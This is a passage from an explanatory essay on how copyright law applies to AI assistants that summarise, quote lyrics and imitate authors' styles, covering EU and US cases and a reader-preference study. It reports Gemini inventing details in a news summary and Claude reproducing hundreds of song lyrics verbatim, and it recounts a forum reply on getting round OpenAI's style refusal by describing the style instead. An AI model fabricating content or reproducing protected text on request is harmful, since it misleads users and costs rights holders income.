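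The second depends on the answer. The answer infringes if it both recognisably reuses the article's form of expression and reuses enough of it that the user no longer needs the original. An answer that makes the article unnecessary simply by stating the facts is lawful. An answer that echoes a phrase or two but leaves the user needing the rest seems to be lawful too.

Paraphrasing is not a defence by itself, as Rijo reports, because an answer can copy the way an article tells its story without copying its sentences. Suppose the reporter opened the pool article with an 80-year-old swimmer locking her locker for the last time, went back to the council's budget, and returned to the swimmer at the end. A chatbot that told the story in the same order, in different words, would reproduce most of what made the article worth reading. If it gave only the vote, the date and the cost of repairs, it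 would be reporting the news. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, similarly advises developers in Germany that they may summarise facts freely but should not let their systems retell an article close to its text. He also recommends linking to the source.

A single answer in which an article is recognisable may reproduce the article without making it available to the public, which is a separate part of the right. For an article to be made available, Szpunar generally requires its form of expression to appear systematically in answers to questions about it. The chatbot's provider may then be responsible, depending on its business model and precautions.

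It makes little difference that anyone can read the article for free. Szpunar returned to this point on 19 November 2026, in an opinion about a Belgian law on payments to publishers and artists. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that the publisher's right doesn't apply when publishers put their own work on an online service, but does apply when a service provider reuses an article the publisher has already put online, because that is a separate act.

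Neither opinion binds the court. Cornelißen notes that the judges often follow their advocates general, and that on 4 November they had not set a date for the judgment in *Like Company*. Until they rule, developers can treat Szpunar's test as a good guess about European law on news.

The test also depends on a judgement about readers for which there is little evidence. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, counted 34 claims about the market in the opinion, 18 of which cited no source. Szpunar suggested, for example, that chatbot answers may complement the press rather than replace it. The only measurement Schrepel found to support any of the 34 claims was a figure for searches that end without a click, which came from a marketing website and is disputed by Google. This lack of evidence makes it hard to tell whether the rule will protect publishers'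 income, as it is supposed to. It matters less for individual answers, because a judge can compare an answer with the article and see what a reader would miss.

Schrepel doubts that it will. Szpunar thought publishers would have a strong bargaining position, because they can block chatbots that need their articles. But Szpunar also acknowledged that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in search results. A small news site could lose more readers that way than it loses to the chatbot.

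### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The example from Like Company itself doesn't fit the test neatly. In July 2023 one of the company's websites reported that Kozsó, a Hungarian singer, wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton, as he had dreamed of doing for more than 20 years. Someone later asked Gemini for a Hungarian summary of the article, naming the website. According to Rijo, the reply described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, with 1,000 cubic metres of water, and mentioned critics who feared for the dolphins and the environment.

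The article mentioned no pool, measurements or critics. The figures are also inconsistent, since a pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres if its depth were uniform.

Accounts of Gemini's answer in the Hungarian case differ. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the case as concerning text "partially identical" to the content of a publisher's website. Bonadio (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, states that Gemini accurately summarized the key information, but Szpunar observed that a series of statements in Gemini's summary had no basis in the article. Szpunar's description is compatible with the Court's, because an answer could share some words with an article and still invent much of its content, but it is difficult to reconcile with Bonadio's.

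The details Gemini invented help Google in court. They don't copy anything the publisher wrote, and someone who has read about the invented pool still needs the article to find out what Kozsó actually proposed. According to Rijo, Szpunar concluded that the example doesn't appear to meet his test.

But the user doesn't know that the pool is imaginary. She received a fluent, detailed summary and will probably look no further. Like Company earns its money from advertisements on its pages, so it loses revenue when she doesn't visit, whether the summary is true or false. Whether a false summary replaces the article depends on what it means to need the original. It hardly ever does if a reader needs the article whenever the summary fails to convey its content, but a confident false summary replaces it as well as a true one if she needs it only when she feels that something is missing.

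Szpunar's conclusion fits the first meaning better, and that meaning is also the sensible one for a right that protects expression, since it would be absurd for a publisher to own sentences it never printed. False summaries harm publishers and readers, but a rule about copying is a poor remedy for harm caused by falsehood. Developers shouldn't take the case as a reason to tolerate mistakes. An assistant that has the article can report its facts correctly in its own words and link to it.

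The wording of the request might also matter. Bonadio stresses that the user asked for a summary of one particular publication rather than asking about the singer's plans in general. An answer to the general question could draw on several sources, which would make it unlikely to follow any one reporter's account. But Bonadio also says the article contained details that few others had reported, so a general question might have led Gemini to the same page. An assistant with only one account to work from has to be more careful not to copy its structure. The assistant is still free to repeat the details, which is hard on a small publisher whose main asset is an exclusive story.

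Hong reported that at the hearing, Like Company's lawyer, Gyula Rátz, called the dolphin answer only one illustration of a broader problem. He may be right that other answers followed the publisher's articles more closely, but the publisher would have to produce those answers before anyone could compare them with the articles.

### Four answers about one chapter

Suppose a user asks what happens in chapter three of a novel published last year. In that chapter the heroine, Nora, leaves home, and one sentence reads, "The key went into the flour, and she smoothed the top with the back of a spoon, as her mother used to." An assistant that has the text could answer in four ways. The last column applies if copyright still protects the novel and the user has not explained the request.

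| Answer | Sample | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence synopsis | "Nora quarrels with her father and leaves home. She reaches the station too late for the last train." | Give it in full |
| Thematic summary | "The chapter treats family life as a debt. Nora's father lists what she has cost him, and she leaves wondering what she still owes." | Give it in full |
| Scene-by-scene retelling | "Nora finds the piano gone. Her father says he sold it to pay for her schooling. While he sleeps, she packs, hides her key in the flour and walks along the canal," continuing for 1,500 words | Give a shorter version and mention that it is shorter |
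| Close paraphrase | "She pushed the key into the flour and levelled it with the back of a spoon, the way her mother once had," continuing for the whole chapter | Decline to paraphrase the chapter and offer a summary |

The synopsis reveals two events and little of the invented detail around them. It is far less detailed than the summary that worried Judge Stein, and anyone who wants to read the novel still needs a copy. Sag's warning applies here. If assistants refused to give synopses because of a ruling about a much fuller summary, they would withhold what people have always told each other about books. Adding a caveat about copyright would also be pointless.

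A thematic summary several paragraphs long can be safer than a shorter plot summary, because it uses the events as evidence for a claim about the chapter, and fair use favours criticism and comment. Stein listed "themes" among the things ChatGPT had parroted, but a theme such as family debt is an idea that any novelist may use. The assistant should mention the piano if it helps to explain the father's behaviour, but it need not recount Nora's journey along the canal.

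The assistant should start to hold back at the retelling. ChatGPT's summary of the whole of *A Game of Thrones* was 580 words long, while this answer uses 1,500 for one chapter and keeps the author's order of scenes and many of her small inventions. A paragraph on the chapter's main events would serve most purposes. The assistant could add "I've kept this short instead of retelling every scene, but I can answer questions about it." If the user has forgotten why the father sold the piano and asks, the assistant should tell her.

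The assistant also has to keep track of the conversation. A 1,500-word retelling of one chapter might be defensible, but a user who keeps asking for the next one will have 45,000 words by the end of a 30-chapter novel. That is a condensed edition of the book, and it is much closer to the older New York cases than to a book report. The assistant can reasonably shorten its answers as the requests accumulate, provided it tells the user.

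The close paraphrase changes some of the wording but keeps nearly everything else. The flour, the spoon and the memory of the mother appear in the same order and serve the same purpose. Someone who read it would know the chapter almost as well as someone who had bought the book. German courts, which test whether a new text keeps the unique character of the old one, would probably find that this one does. Further rewording would hide the source from a reader but remove little of what the author invented.

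New facts could change this grade more than any of the others. If Nora's creator asks for her own chapter in plainer prose for the radio, the assistant should write the full paraphrase. A user who pastes in a draft and discusses what the producer wants is much more believable as the author than someone who names a bestseller and asks for it "in different words". A user learning English who pastes in a difficult paragraph also has a good claim to a simpler version, since she already has the original and the paraphrase helps her read it. Her claim is weaker if she wants the whole novel rewritten.

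For the swimming pool article, the third answer would move up a grade. The assistant could report every vote, date and cost, because the reporter didn't invent them, as long as it left out the swimmer and her locker. If the user asked for a paragraph-by-paragraph paraphrase, the assistant should still give a shorter answer and a link.

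## Long quotations and song lyrics

A quotation copies the author's sentences, so someone who quotes can't argue, as someone who summarizes might, that she took only facts. Whether the quotation is lawful depends on how much of the work she took, why she took it and how the copying affects the author's market, so a word count alone isn't enough to determine it.

### Two lines of a song, one page of a novel

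Two eight-word lines are 8% of a 200-word song lyric, whereas a full page is a third of 1% of a 300-page novel. If the two lines are the chorus, a court may also regard them as the most important part of the song, since they are what listeners remember.

Quoting even a tiny share of a long book can fall outside fair use. *The Nation* magazine printed about 300 words from Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs, a manuscript of more than 200,000 words. The excerpts included Ford's account of pardoning Richard Nixon, which was what readers most wanted. Another magazine, which had agreed to pay for an early extract, cancelled the deal. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court rejected *The Nation*'s fair use defence.

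A good purpose can justify taking the best-known part of a work. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the rap group 2 Live Crew copied the first line of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" for a parody. The Supreme Court accepted that the line might be the heart of the song, but reasoned that a parody has to take something recognisable or nobody will know its target. It sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether the parody was fair use.

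Lyrics also have a market that most prose lacks. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), a filing in a case against Anthropic, a group of music publishers describe licensing lyrics for greeting cards and merchandise, and to websites and streaming services where people look up the words of a song, identify one they half remember or read a translation. Someone who prints two lines on a birthday card is taking something that publishers sell in that form, while hardly anyone sells single pages of a novel. A critic who quotes the same two lines to explain why a song is sad isn't competing with birthday cards, so she has a much better claim to fair use.

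### The case over 499 songs

Eight companies from the Universal, Concord and ABKCO music groups brought that case in October 2023. It is before Judge Eumi Lee in a federal court in California. In March 2026 the publishers asked her for partial summary judgment, which is a decision without trial on points where the evidence leaves no real dispute. They argue that Anthropic copied the lyrics to 499 songs while training Claude and again in Claude's answers, and that neither kind of copying was fair use.

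Investigators working for the publishers asked Claude for the lyrics of the 499 songs, and it produced a verbatim or nearly verbatim copy of every one. The publishers also quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "everyone agrees the models shouldn't be verbatim outputting copyrighted content". They cite *Harper & Row* to argue that fair use doesn't excuse such output. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the Court gave great weight to the fact that Ford had not yet published his book, and these songs have been on sale for years. But they hardly need it, because a complete lyric supplied on request with no comment can be used in place of a licensed lyrics site.

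Anthropic filed its own motion for summary judgment in April. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks AI copyright cases, the company says that it collected the lyrics along with a great deal of other web text and that training on them was a transformative fair use. Konnath (2026), in *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight*, reports that Anthropic compared Claude's learning to the way people learn from reading. As for Claude's answers, Anthropic argues mainly that the user who asks for a lyric is the infringer, and that the publishers' own agents wrote many of the prompts.

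Investigators' prompts are adequate evidence that Claude could reproduce the songs. The publishers cite earlier rulings that a copy delivered to a rights holder's investigator counts as infringement. But the prompts are little evidence of how often ordinary users ask Claude for lyrics, which affects how much business the lyrics sites might lose. The publishers answer that they only need to show that harm would follow if the practice became widespread.

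Anthropic relies on two rulings from 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges of the same federal court found that training on books was fair use. The plaintiffs in those cases had no evidence that the models reproduced their books for users. The *Bartz* judge wrote that if they had, "this would be a different case". The lyrics suit does include such evidence, so the model's answers may affect the outcome on training as well. PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026) summarises a further argument the publishers made in August, that if Anthropic had no particular need for lyrics, it had no justification for copying them.

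Judge Lee heard the motions on 21 October. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that she seemed open to the fair use defence for training, thought that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, and asked how to "slice and dice" the case. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at another hearing on 30 October she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute. These remarks are not rulings, and nobody had reported a ruling by early December.

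Her complaint is a practical one. The publishers' motion covers at least three sorts of output:

- lyrics that Claude reproduced when someone asked for them
- lyrics, sometimes altered or combined with other text, that Claude produced in response to other requests
- "new" lyrics that Claude wrote after training on the publishers' songs

Requests involving song lyrics raise different legal issues, so a single answer to "may Claude output lyrics?" would be wrong for some of them. An assistant that refuses all these requests makes the same mistake as one that fulfills them all.

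### Mash-ups and new songs

The publishers call Claude's mash-ups "unlicensed commercial remixes", and they have a strong precedent in *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020). In that case the Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind Judge Lee, rejected fair use for an illustrated book that combined Dr. Seuss with *Star Trek*. The book borrowed heavily from Dr. Seuss without commenting on him, and its makers meant to sell it.

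Judge Lee's remark is still defensible, because "mash-up" covers very different works. One that joins the complete verse of one hit to the complete chorus of another has taken most of two songs, and is much like the *Star Trek* book. A comic song that borrows four words from each to make fun of both is closer to *Campbell*. If a user asks for a song about two famous break-up ballads arguing with each other, the assistant can write it with new words and a recognisable phrase or two, but shouldn't assemble it from whole verses.

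A wholly new lyric is a safer output than either. The publishers still object that machine-written songs will crowd human ones out of playlists and take a share of streaming royalties, a harm known as market dilution. They quote the *Kadrey* judge, who thought a flood of competing works could count against fair use for training even if those works don't infringe copyright. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group, denies that dilution is a copyright harm and compares the publishers' fears to Hollywood's campaign against the video recorder. It also stresses that a person usually directs the writing of such works, choosing an idea and prompting the AI until they get what they want.

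There isn't much evidence of dilution so far. Anthropic quotes Universal Music as telling investors in March 2026 that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue". Universal was describing the present, and a judge may also consider what would happen if the practice spread. But dilution is an argument about whether Anthropic could lawfully train on the songs, so it gives an assistant no reason to refuse a user who wants an original verse for her sister's wedding, provided the verse doesn't copy anyone's words.

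### Guardrails as a promise and as evidence

Guardrails are the filters and instructions that developers use to stop a model from producing certain output, such as protected lyrics. In the lyrics case, they have been part of a settlement, and the publishers have also used them to support their arguments.

Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Music Publishers Spar Over AI's Lyrical Intentions* (2024) reports that at a hearing in November 2024, the publishers asked Judge Lee to order Anthropic to keep its guardrails and to stop training future models on their lyrics. The two sides then settled the guardrails request, with Anthropic agreeing to maintain its existing guardrails, apply similar ones to new models, and investigate if the publishers reported that lyrics were getting through. Judge Lee approved the agreement in January 2025. It contained no admission of infringement and did not cover training.

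In March 2025 she refused to block the training while the case went on. TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies* quotes her finding that the publishers' declarations "fail to identify any specific harm" to their reputation from training. Many of their worries, such as missing credits and AI mash-ups, were about output, which the agreement already covered.

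That October, the guardrails came up again as evidence when Judge Lee let the publishers pursue claims that Anthropic was responsible for infringement by Claude's users. Complete Music Update reported that she thought Anthropic's own safety features proved it knew users were generating lyrics. "Proved" is too strong for a ruling on a motion to dismiss, and the passage quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic must face music publishers' copyright claims after Judge denies dismissal motion* begins "Based on these allegations". Anthropic says that the publishers dropped these claims in April 2026, the night before it filed its brief. The publishers still cite the guardrails to argue that a company able to filter Claude's answers controls those answers and can't blame the user.

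Developers are better off with guardrails than without them. Without guardrails, the assistant will print whole lyrics, and those copies are the publishers' clearest evidence. Effective guardrails may even remove a claim. The music company BMG has also sued Anthropic, and PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026) reports that Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss the output claim for its newer models. The judge will hear that motion in February 2027.

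### Twenty thousand more songs

By September 2026, Anthropic faced five lawsuits over music, according to Fortune (2026). The publishers behind the 499-song case filed the largest in January, over more than 20,000 works, and are seeking more than $3 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) reports that the publishers accuse Anthropic of downloading pirated lyrics with BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, and are also suing Amodei and his co-founder Benjamin Mann.

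On 4 November a federal judge in California dismissed claims against Anthropic and Amodei in this suit but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint. The whole suit probably hasn't failed, though Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* could give that impression. PayAuthors' *Dario Amodei asks the court to dismiss the music publishers' direct torrenting* (2026) reports that Amodei challenged the piracy claim against himself, while Anthropic challenged only the claims about Claude's output and the removal of copyright notices. The piracy claim against the company presumably survives.

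The dismissal doesn't make it lawful to print a lyric. A judge can dismiss a claim because the complaint lacks detail, and the publishers, who have permission to amend, may be able to add the missing detail.

### The Munich ruling on memorised lyrics

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court decided much of what Judge Lee is still considering. It ruled for GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German songwriters, in a suit against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics, in whole or in large part, in response to simple requests.

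The court reasoned that OpenAI's models could not have done this unless they contained the lyrics in some form, and held that fixing a lyric in a model's weights is itself copying. The U.S. Copyright Office had drawn a similar inference about weights earlier that year. OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception, which lets companies copy works to analyse them. In the court's view, the exception covers extracting information from a lyric but not retaining the lyric itself. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the answers, rather than the users, because the users had only asked a plain question.

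OpenAI's appeal was still pending in July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de. That month the same court largely sided with GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates complete songs, in a case about six hits including "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young". That judgment isn't final either. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno has to pay damages, while laut.de reports that the question of payment hasn't been finally decided. Most likely, the court found Suno liable in principle and will set the amount after Suno discloses its profits, as the court ordered.

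If the reasoning about weights is upheld on appeal, withholding lyrics from users will solve only part of OpenAI's problem in Germany, because the model itself can still be an unlawful copy. Graded compliance controls only what reaches the user. The developer needs other ways to deal with what the model has memorised, such as buying licences or removing the lyrics from the training data.

The Munich ruling is also less permissive than American law about lyrics quoted without commentary. The quotation exception covers only words that serve the quoter's own purpose, and ChatGPT had simply printed the songs. If ChatGPT had quoted one line in a paragraph about the songwriter's use of rhyme, OpenAI would have had a much better argument about that answer, but not about the model's weights.

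### Fixed limits

A court can spend three years weighing how much of a work was quoted, for what purpose, and with what effect on its market, but an assistant has only a few seconds. Developers are therefore tempted to replace the legal test with a number. The best-known legal model for this is the German statute on upload platforms, which sets a threshold of 160 characters.

The statute dates from 2021, when European law made platforms responsible for blocking protected works that users upload. Automatic filters can't recognise a quotation or a parody, so German legislators gave small extracts some protection from them. The law presumes that an upload is lawful, and the platform generally has to leave it up while it handles any complaint, if the extract meets several conditions:

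- it is no longer than 160 characters of text, or 15 seconds of film or sound
- it is less than half of the work
- the user has combined it with other content
- the user earns nothing from it, or next to nothing

A rights holder can still object and win, so the number determines what happens to an upload during a dispute but doesn't make the extract lawful. A chatbot's answer would often fail the other conditions anyway, because a bare extract isn't combined with anything and the company that supplies it usually runs a commercial service.

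The condition about half the work is easy to overlook, but it prevents short works from being reproduced in full. William Carlos Williams's "The Red Wheelbarrow" is 16 words long, or 88 characters with spaces. Williams died in 1963, so the poem remains in copyright in Germany until the end of 2033. An assistant that borrowed only the 160-character limit from the statute would provide the whole poem.

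Suppose a developer tells its assistant never to quote more than 15 consecutive words from any text and never to quote lyrics. The main advantage of these rules is that they are predictable. A program can check the word limit automatically, two users who ask for the same thing get the same answer, and nobody can talk the assistant into an exception by claiming to be related to the songwriter. The developer can also show a court exactly what its policy was. These benefits matter to a company that answers millions of requests and can't have a lawyer review each one.

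The limit most restricts the people with the best legal claims. A critic who wants to show how a poet delays a rhyme across eight lines has to quote all eight, and the American statute lists criticism among its example purposes for fair use. A scholar comparing two translations of the same paragraph needs both paragraphs. An assistant that can't quote these passages can only describe them, so the reader has to trust the description.

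Applying the same limit to all texts would also make assistants wrongly refuse requests for public-domain works such as *Pride and Prejudice*. A developer can avoid most of these refusals by exempting works that are clearly out of copyright.

A low word limit also doesn't reliably prevent copying. A user can ask for the first 15 words, then the next 15, and have a complete 200-word lyric after 14 requests. Counting the words quoted across the whole conversation would help, as would limiting the share of the work that can be quoted, at least for short works whose length the assistant knows.

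A numerical limit is therefore useful as a default that the assistant can depart from for a good reason. When quoting protected text that the model has memorised, the assistant might usually give no more than a sentence or two of prose, or a line or two of a song. If the user is clearly discussing the wording, it can quote as much as the discussion needs. Text the user has pasted in needs a different limit.

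### A student, a song and an essay

Suppose a student writing an essay about grief in popular music asks for the complete lyrics of "Last Ferry", an invented song that stands for any well-known song still in copyright. Its chorus includes the line "The ferry took my brother out and brought the fog back home."

Her purpose is good, but the essay doesn't require the assistant to print the whole song. She will quote and discuss a few lines, and she can read the rest on a licensed site, which is the service the publishers accuse Anthropic of replacing. A complete lyric would also be the kind of output over which the Munich court ruled against OpenAI.

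A direct refusal would be just as poor an answer, because the assistant can help with nearly everything she actually needs. It could reply:

"The song implies a death through the weather and never mentions it. As I remember it, the chorus goes, 'The ferry took my brother out and brought the fog back home.' I may have a word wrong, so it's worth checking the line on a licensed lyrics site before you quote it. I haven't given the full lyrics, but the site should have them."

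The quoted line supports a point about the song, so the answer has a reasonable claim under both American fair use and the European quotation exception. The advice to check the line is useful because models often alter lyrics slightly, and a misquotation would lose the student marks. If the assistant doesn't know the song, it should say so instead of inventing a chorus.

If she finds the lyrics and pastes them into the conversation, the assistant is no longer supplying them, and what it should do depends on what she wants done with them.

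| Request about the pasted lyric | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|
| Analyse the imagery | Answer in full and quote whichever lines the analysis needs |
| Give a literal translation, so that she can understand it | Translate all of it |
| Write a translation that a band can sing and release | Translate a few lines as a sample, explain that releasing a full version needs the publisher's permission, and offer to help her ask for it |
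| Supply the missing second verse | Treat it as a request for memorised text: quote a line if it helps, and send her to a licensed site for the rest |

A request to analyze a lyric is the easiest case. The assistant can quote from the lyric and doesn't need to reprint all of it. An assistant that refuses to discuss a text because it is under copyright is wrongly treating reading as copying.

The literal translation is a hard case because copyright owners control translations as well as copies. The publishers say that people find translated lyrics on their licensees' sites, so a full translation has some effect on an existing market. But the student wants it for private study and already has the original, and a word-for-word version is no substitute for a song. Those reasons are enough for the assistant to translate all of it. If she mentions that the essay will appear in a magazine, the assistant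 should add that she ought to print only the lines she discusses.

None of these excuses applies to a version for the band. It has to rhyme and fit the tune, so it can take the place of an authorised translation, and the band plans to earn money from it. The assistant should change its answer if it learns that she has the publisher's permission or wrote the song.

The request for the second verse shows why the assistant has to check where each part of its answer would come from. She pasted in the first verse, but the second would come from the model's memory, so supplying the first doesn't help justify reproducing it. The publishers say Claude reproduced their lyrics in response to dozens of requests that didn't ask for them directly. A filter that only catches "give me the lyrics to" would miss a request to finish the song.

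## Imitating an author's or artist's style

Anyone may imitate another author's style, because copyright protects expression, and a style (clipped sentences or unreliable narrators, for example) is closer to an idea or a method. The same is true of an illustrator's palette and line. But copyright can protect characters and plots as well as wording, and people who ask an assistant for something "in the style of" a favourite author often want some of those too.

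Someone who imitates only an author's style should usually win a copyright suit in the Ninth Circuit, even though courts there compare the "total concept and feel" of the two works. They also apply an extrinsic test, which compares specific elements, and two poems that share only a manner have few such elements in common.

### A poem, a detective, a sequel and a picture

A user might ask for a poem about her bicycle in the style of a living poet who writes unrhymed couplets about kitchens and ends each poem on a question. The assistant might begin, "The bicycle leans on the fridge all winter. / Who taught it to wait?" This is fine, because nobody owns the couplet form, the subject of kitchens or the habit of ending on a question. It would be a mistake to reuse one of the poet's lines, or to take the poet's best-known poem and replace its kettle with a bicycle but keep every other image. That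 mistake is easiest to make with a poet famous for one poem, because the model may have memorised it and many readers think of it as the poet's style.

A pastiche with a named character is riskier. Sherlock Holmes is free to use because Arthur Conan Doyle died in 1930 and published the last Holmes story in 1927, but a detective whom a living novelist has developed over ten books is not. American courts can protect a sufficiently distinctive character separately from the text he appears in, so a story about that detective may infringe even if it copies none of the novelist's sentences. A story about a different melancholy inspector who distrusts his superiors doesn't infringe, because nobody owns the character type. A parody of the detective has a better fair use argument than a straight imitation, for the reason the Supreme Court gave in *Campbell*.

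An outline for a sequel borrows the original's characters and the events that led to their current situation. Judge Stein discussed one such outline, for a sequel to *A Game of Thrones*, when he let the authors' claim against OpenAI continue. An outline that invents new events and mentions old ones only where necessary borrows much less than one that also retells the first book.

The line between imitating a style and copying a character is easier to see with images. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of her dog and asks for it in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company, with soft painted backgrounds and big skies. The result needn't contain anything the studio drew. But if she also asks for the large grey forest spirit from *My Neighbor Totoro* to sit beside the dog, she is asking for a copy of a character.

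### The Ghibli craze and OpenAI's rule

OpenAI set a different limit on imitating style. On 25 March 2025 it launched a new image generator in ChatGPT, and users soon began turning their photographs into Ghibli-style scenes. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did this with his own profile picture.

The rule was in the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) acknowledged that putting an artist's name in a prompt could produce images resembling that artist's work, and that this had worried the creative community. OpenAI took what it called a "conservative approach" and added a refusal for requests "in the style of a living artist". The card bears the date of the launch, and The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation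 rules for ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI still allowed studio styles, to leave room for fan work, though ChatGPT sometimes blocked Ghibli requests anyway. The date and the permission for studio styles both count against eWeek's headline, which suggests that the refusal ended the craze.

The distinction produces odd results. Many people would describe Ghibli's look as the style of Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, who was 84 at the time. Under the rule as OpenAI explained it, a user who typed his name should have been refused, but could have got much the same picture by typing the studio's name instead.

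A better defence of the distinction between studios and living artists than the one OpenAI gave is that imitating an artist is more likely to replace work the artist sells. A picture of a user's dog in Ghibli's style doesn't replace a Ghibli film, but a picture in the style of an illustrator who makes her living from pet portraits could replace a commission. However, this defence supports a rule based on whether the image competes with what the artist or studio sells. Under that rule, a small studio that sells portraits would deserve the same caution as the illustrator, and a living film director might not.

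The refusal was also easy to get around. In *GPT 4o image generation Hitting the "content policies" restrictions on literally EVERYTHING*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, one reply explains that a request failed because it named Alex Webb, a living photographer. It recommends describing the look in adjectives and photographic terms instead, and gives a sample prompt describing golden-orange sunlight and dusty haze. This redirection is sensible, and it also lets the user get a very similar photograph, so the rule restricted the use of Webb's name more than the use of his style.

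It is unclear whether the refusal still applies in OpenAI's later image generators. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, published in April, nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), published in September, mentions artists' styles. Both describe safeguards built on those of the preceding version, which is weak evidence that the refusal remains.

The April card does describe a technique that would suit these requests. OpenAI trained the generator's "thinking" mode with safe completion to turn a forbidden request into a permissible picture where it can. On prompts designed to produce forbidden images, 6.7% of this mode's pictures broke the rules before filtering, compared with 22% in the ordinary mode. The prompts covered subjects such as violence and sex, so these figures don't measure how the mode handles styles. But the same method could, in principle, give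 the user a picture of her dog and an invented forest creature in place of Totoro.

### Fifty authors, imitated by people and machines

How much an imitation threatens a writer depends partly on how good it is. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested this with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. They wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie.

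Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what the new passage should contain. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means training it further, a step an ordinary user wouldn't take. They made a separate version of the model for each of 30 of the living authors, trained on that author's complete works.

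The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared passages in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Readers chose either the better-written passage or, with a real passage by the author for comparison, the one closer to the author's style. The table gives the estimated chance that a reader chose the AI passage.

| Readers and question | AI working from a prompt | AI fine-tuned on the author |
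|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 74% (8.16) |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% (0.13) | 58% (1.87) |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% (1.06) | 80% (16.65) |
| General readers: better written | 57% (1.82) | 70% (5.42) |

The figures in brackets are odds ratios reported by Chakrabarty and colleagues. A ratio above 1 means readers favoured the AI. The percentages for prompted text are derived from these ratios. An odds ratio of 16.65 corresponds to readers choosing the AI only four times out of five.

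The trained writers disliked the prompted passages but preferred the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning also removed most signs of machine writing, such as clichés. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. General readers already slightly preferred the prompted passages for quality, at 57%, but they hardly agreed with one another about which passages were better. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages to human ones.

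The prompted results are the relevant ones for assistants, because users type requests and don't train models on a novelist's complete works. Those results probably understate what assistants can do today, since all three models date from 2024.

The experiment is weaker evidence about harm to the imitated authors. Readers compared the AI passages with other people's imitations, not with writing by Atwood or the other imitated authors. The passages were also only 450 words long, far shorter than a book. Readers didn't know that AI had written half of what they read, and some might have chosen differently if they had.

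Each imitation followed a detailed description of a real passage by the author. The fine-tuned passages shared few words with the originals, and Chakrabarty and colleagues treat them as copying no protected text, but some may be closer to paraphrases of the described scenes than to new work. Fine-tuning can further blur the line between style and expression. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary prompting for an author's style yielded almost no verbatim text, while models further trained on authors' books could reproduce long passages.

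### Market dilution

If an imitation copies nothing protected, the author can't sue over it as a copy. But under the theory of market dilution, which the music publishers use against Anthropic, if a flood of lawful imitations reduces sales of the originals, training the model that produced them may not be fair use.

The U.S. Copyright Office endorsed this reasoning in its May 2025 report, while admitting that it was "uncharted territory". It gave the example of romance novels. If thousands of AI-generated romances go on sale, people will probably buy fewer of the human-written ones that the model was trained on. The Office added that output that resembles the training material in style can also cause harm.

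Judge Vince Chhabria took up the theory a month later in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) notes that he had repeatedly asked about flooded markets during oral argument. He ruled for Meta, but he accepted that "indirect substitution is still substitution" and set out what authors would need to show in a later case, including whether AI books compete in the same market as theirs and how many sales the authors lose. He expected the effect to vary by author. He thought Agatha Christie's readers would stay loyal, but that AI-generated mysteries might keep an unknown writer from becoming the next Christie.

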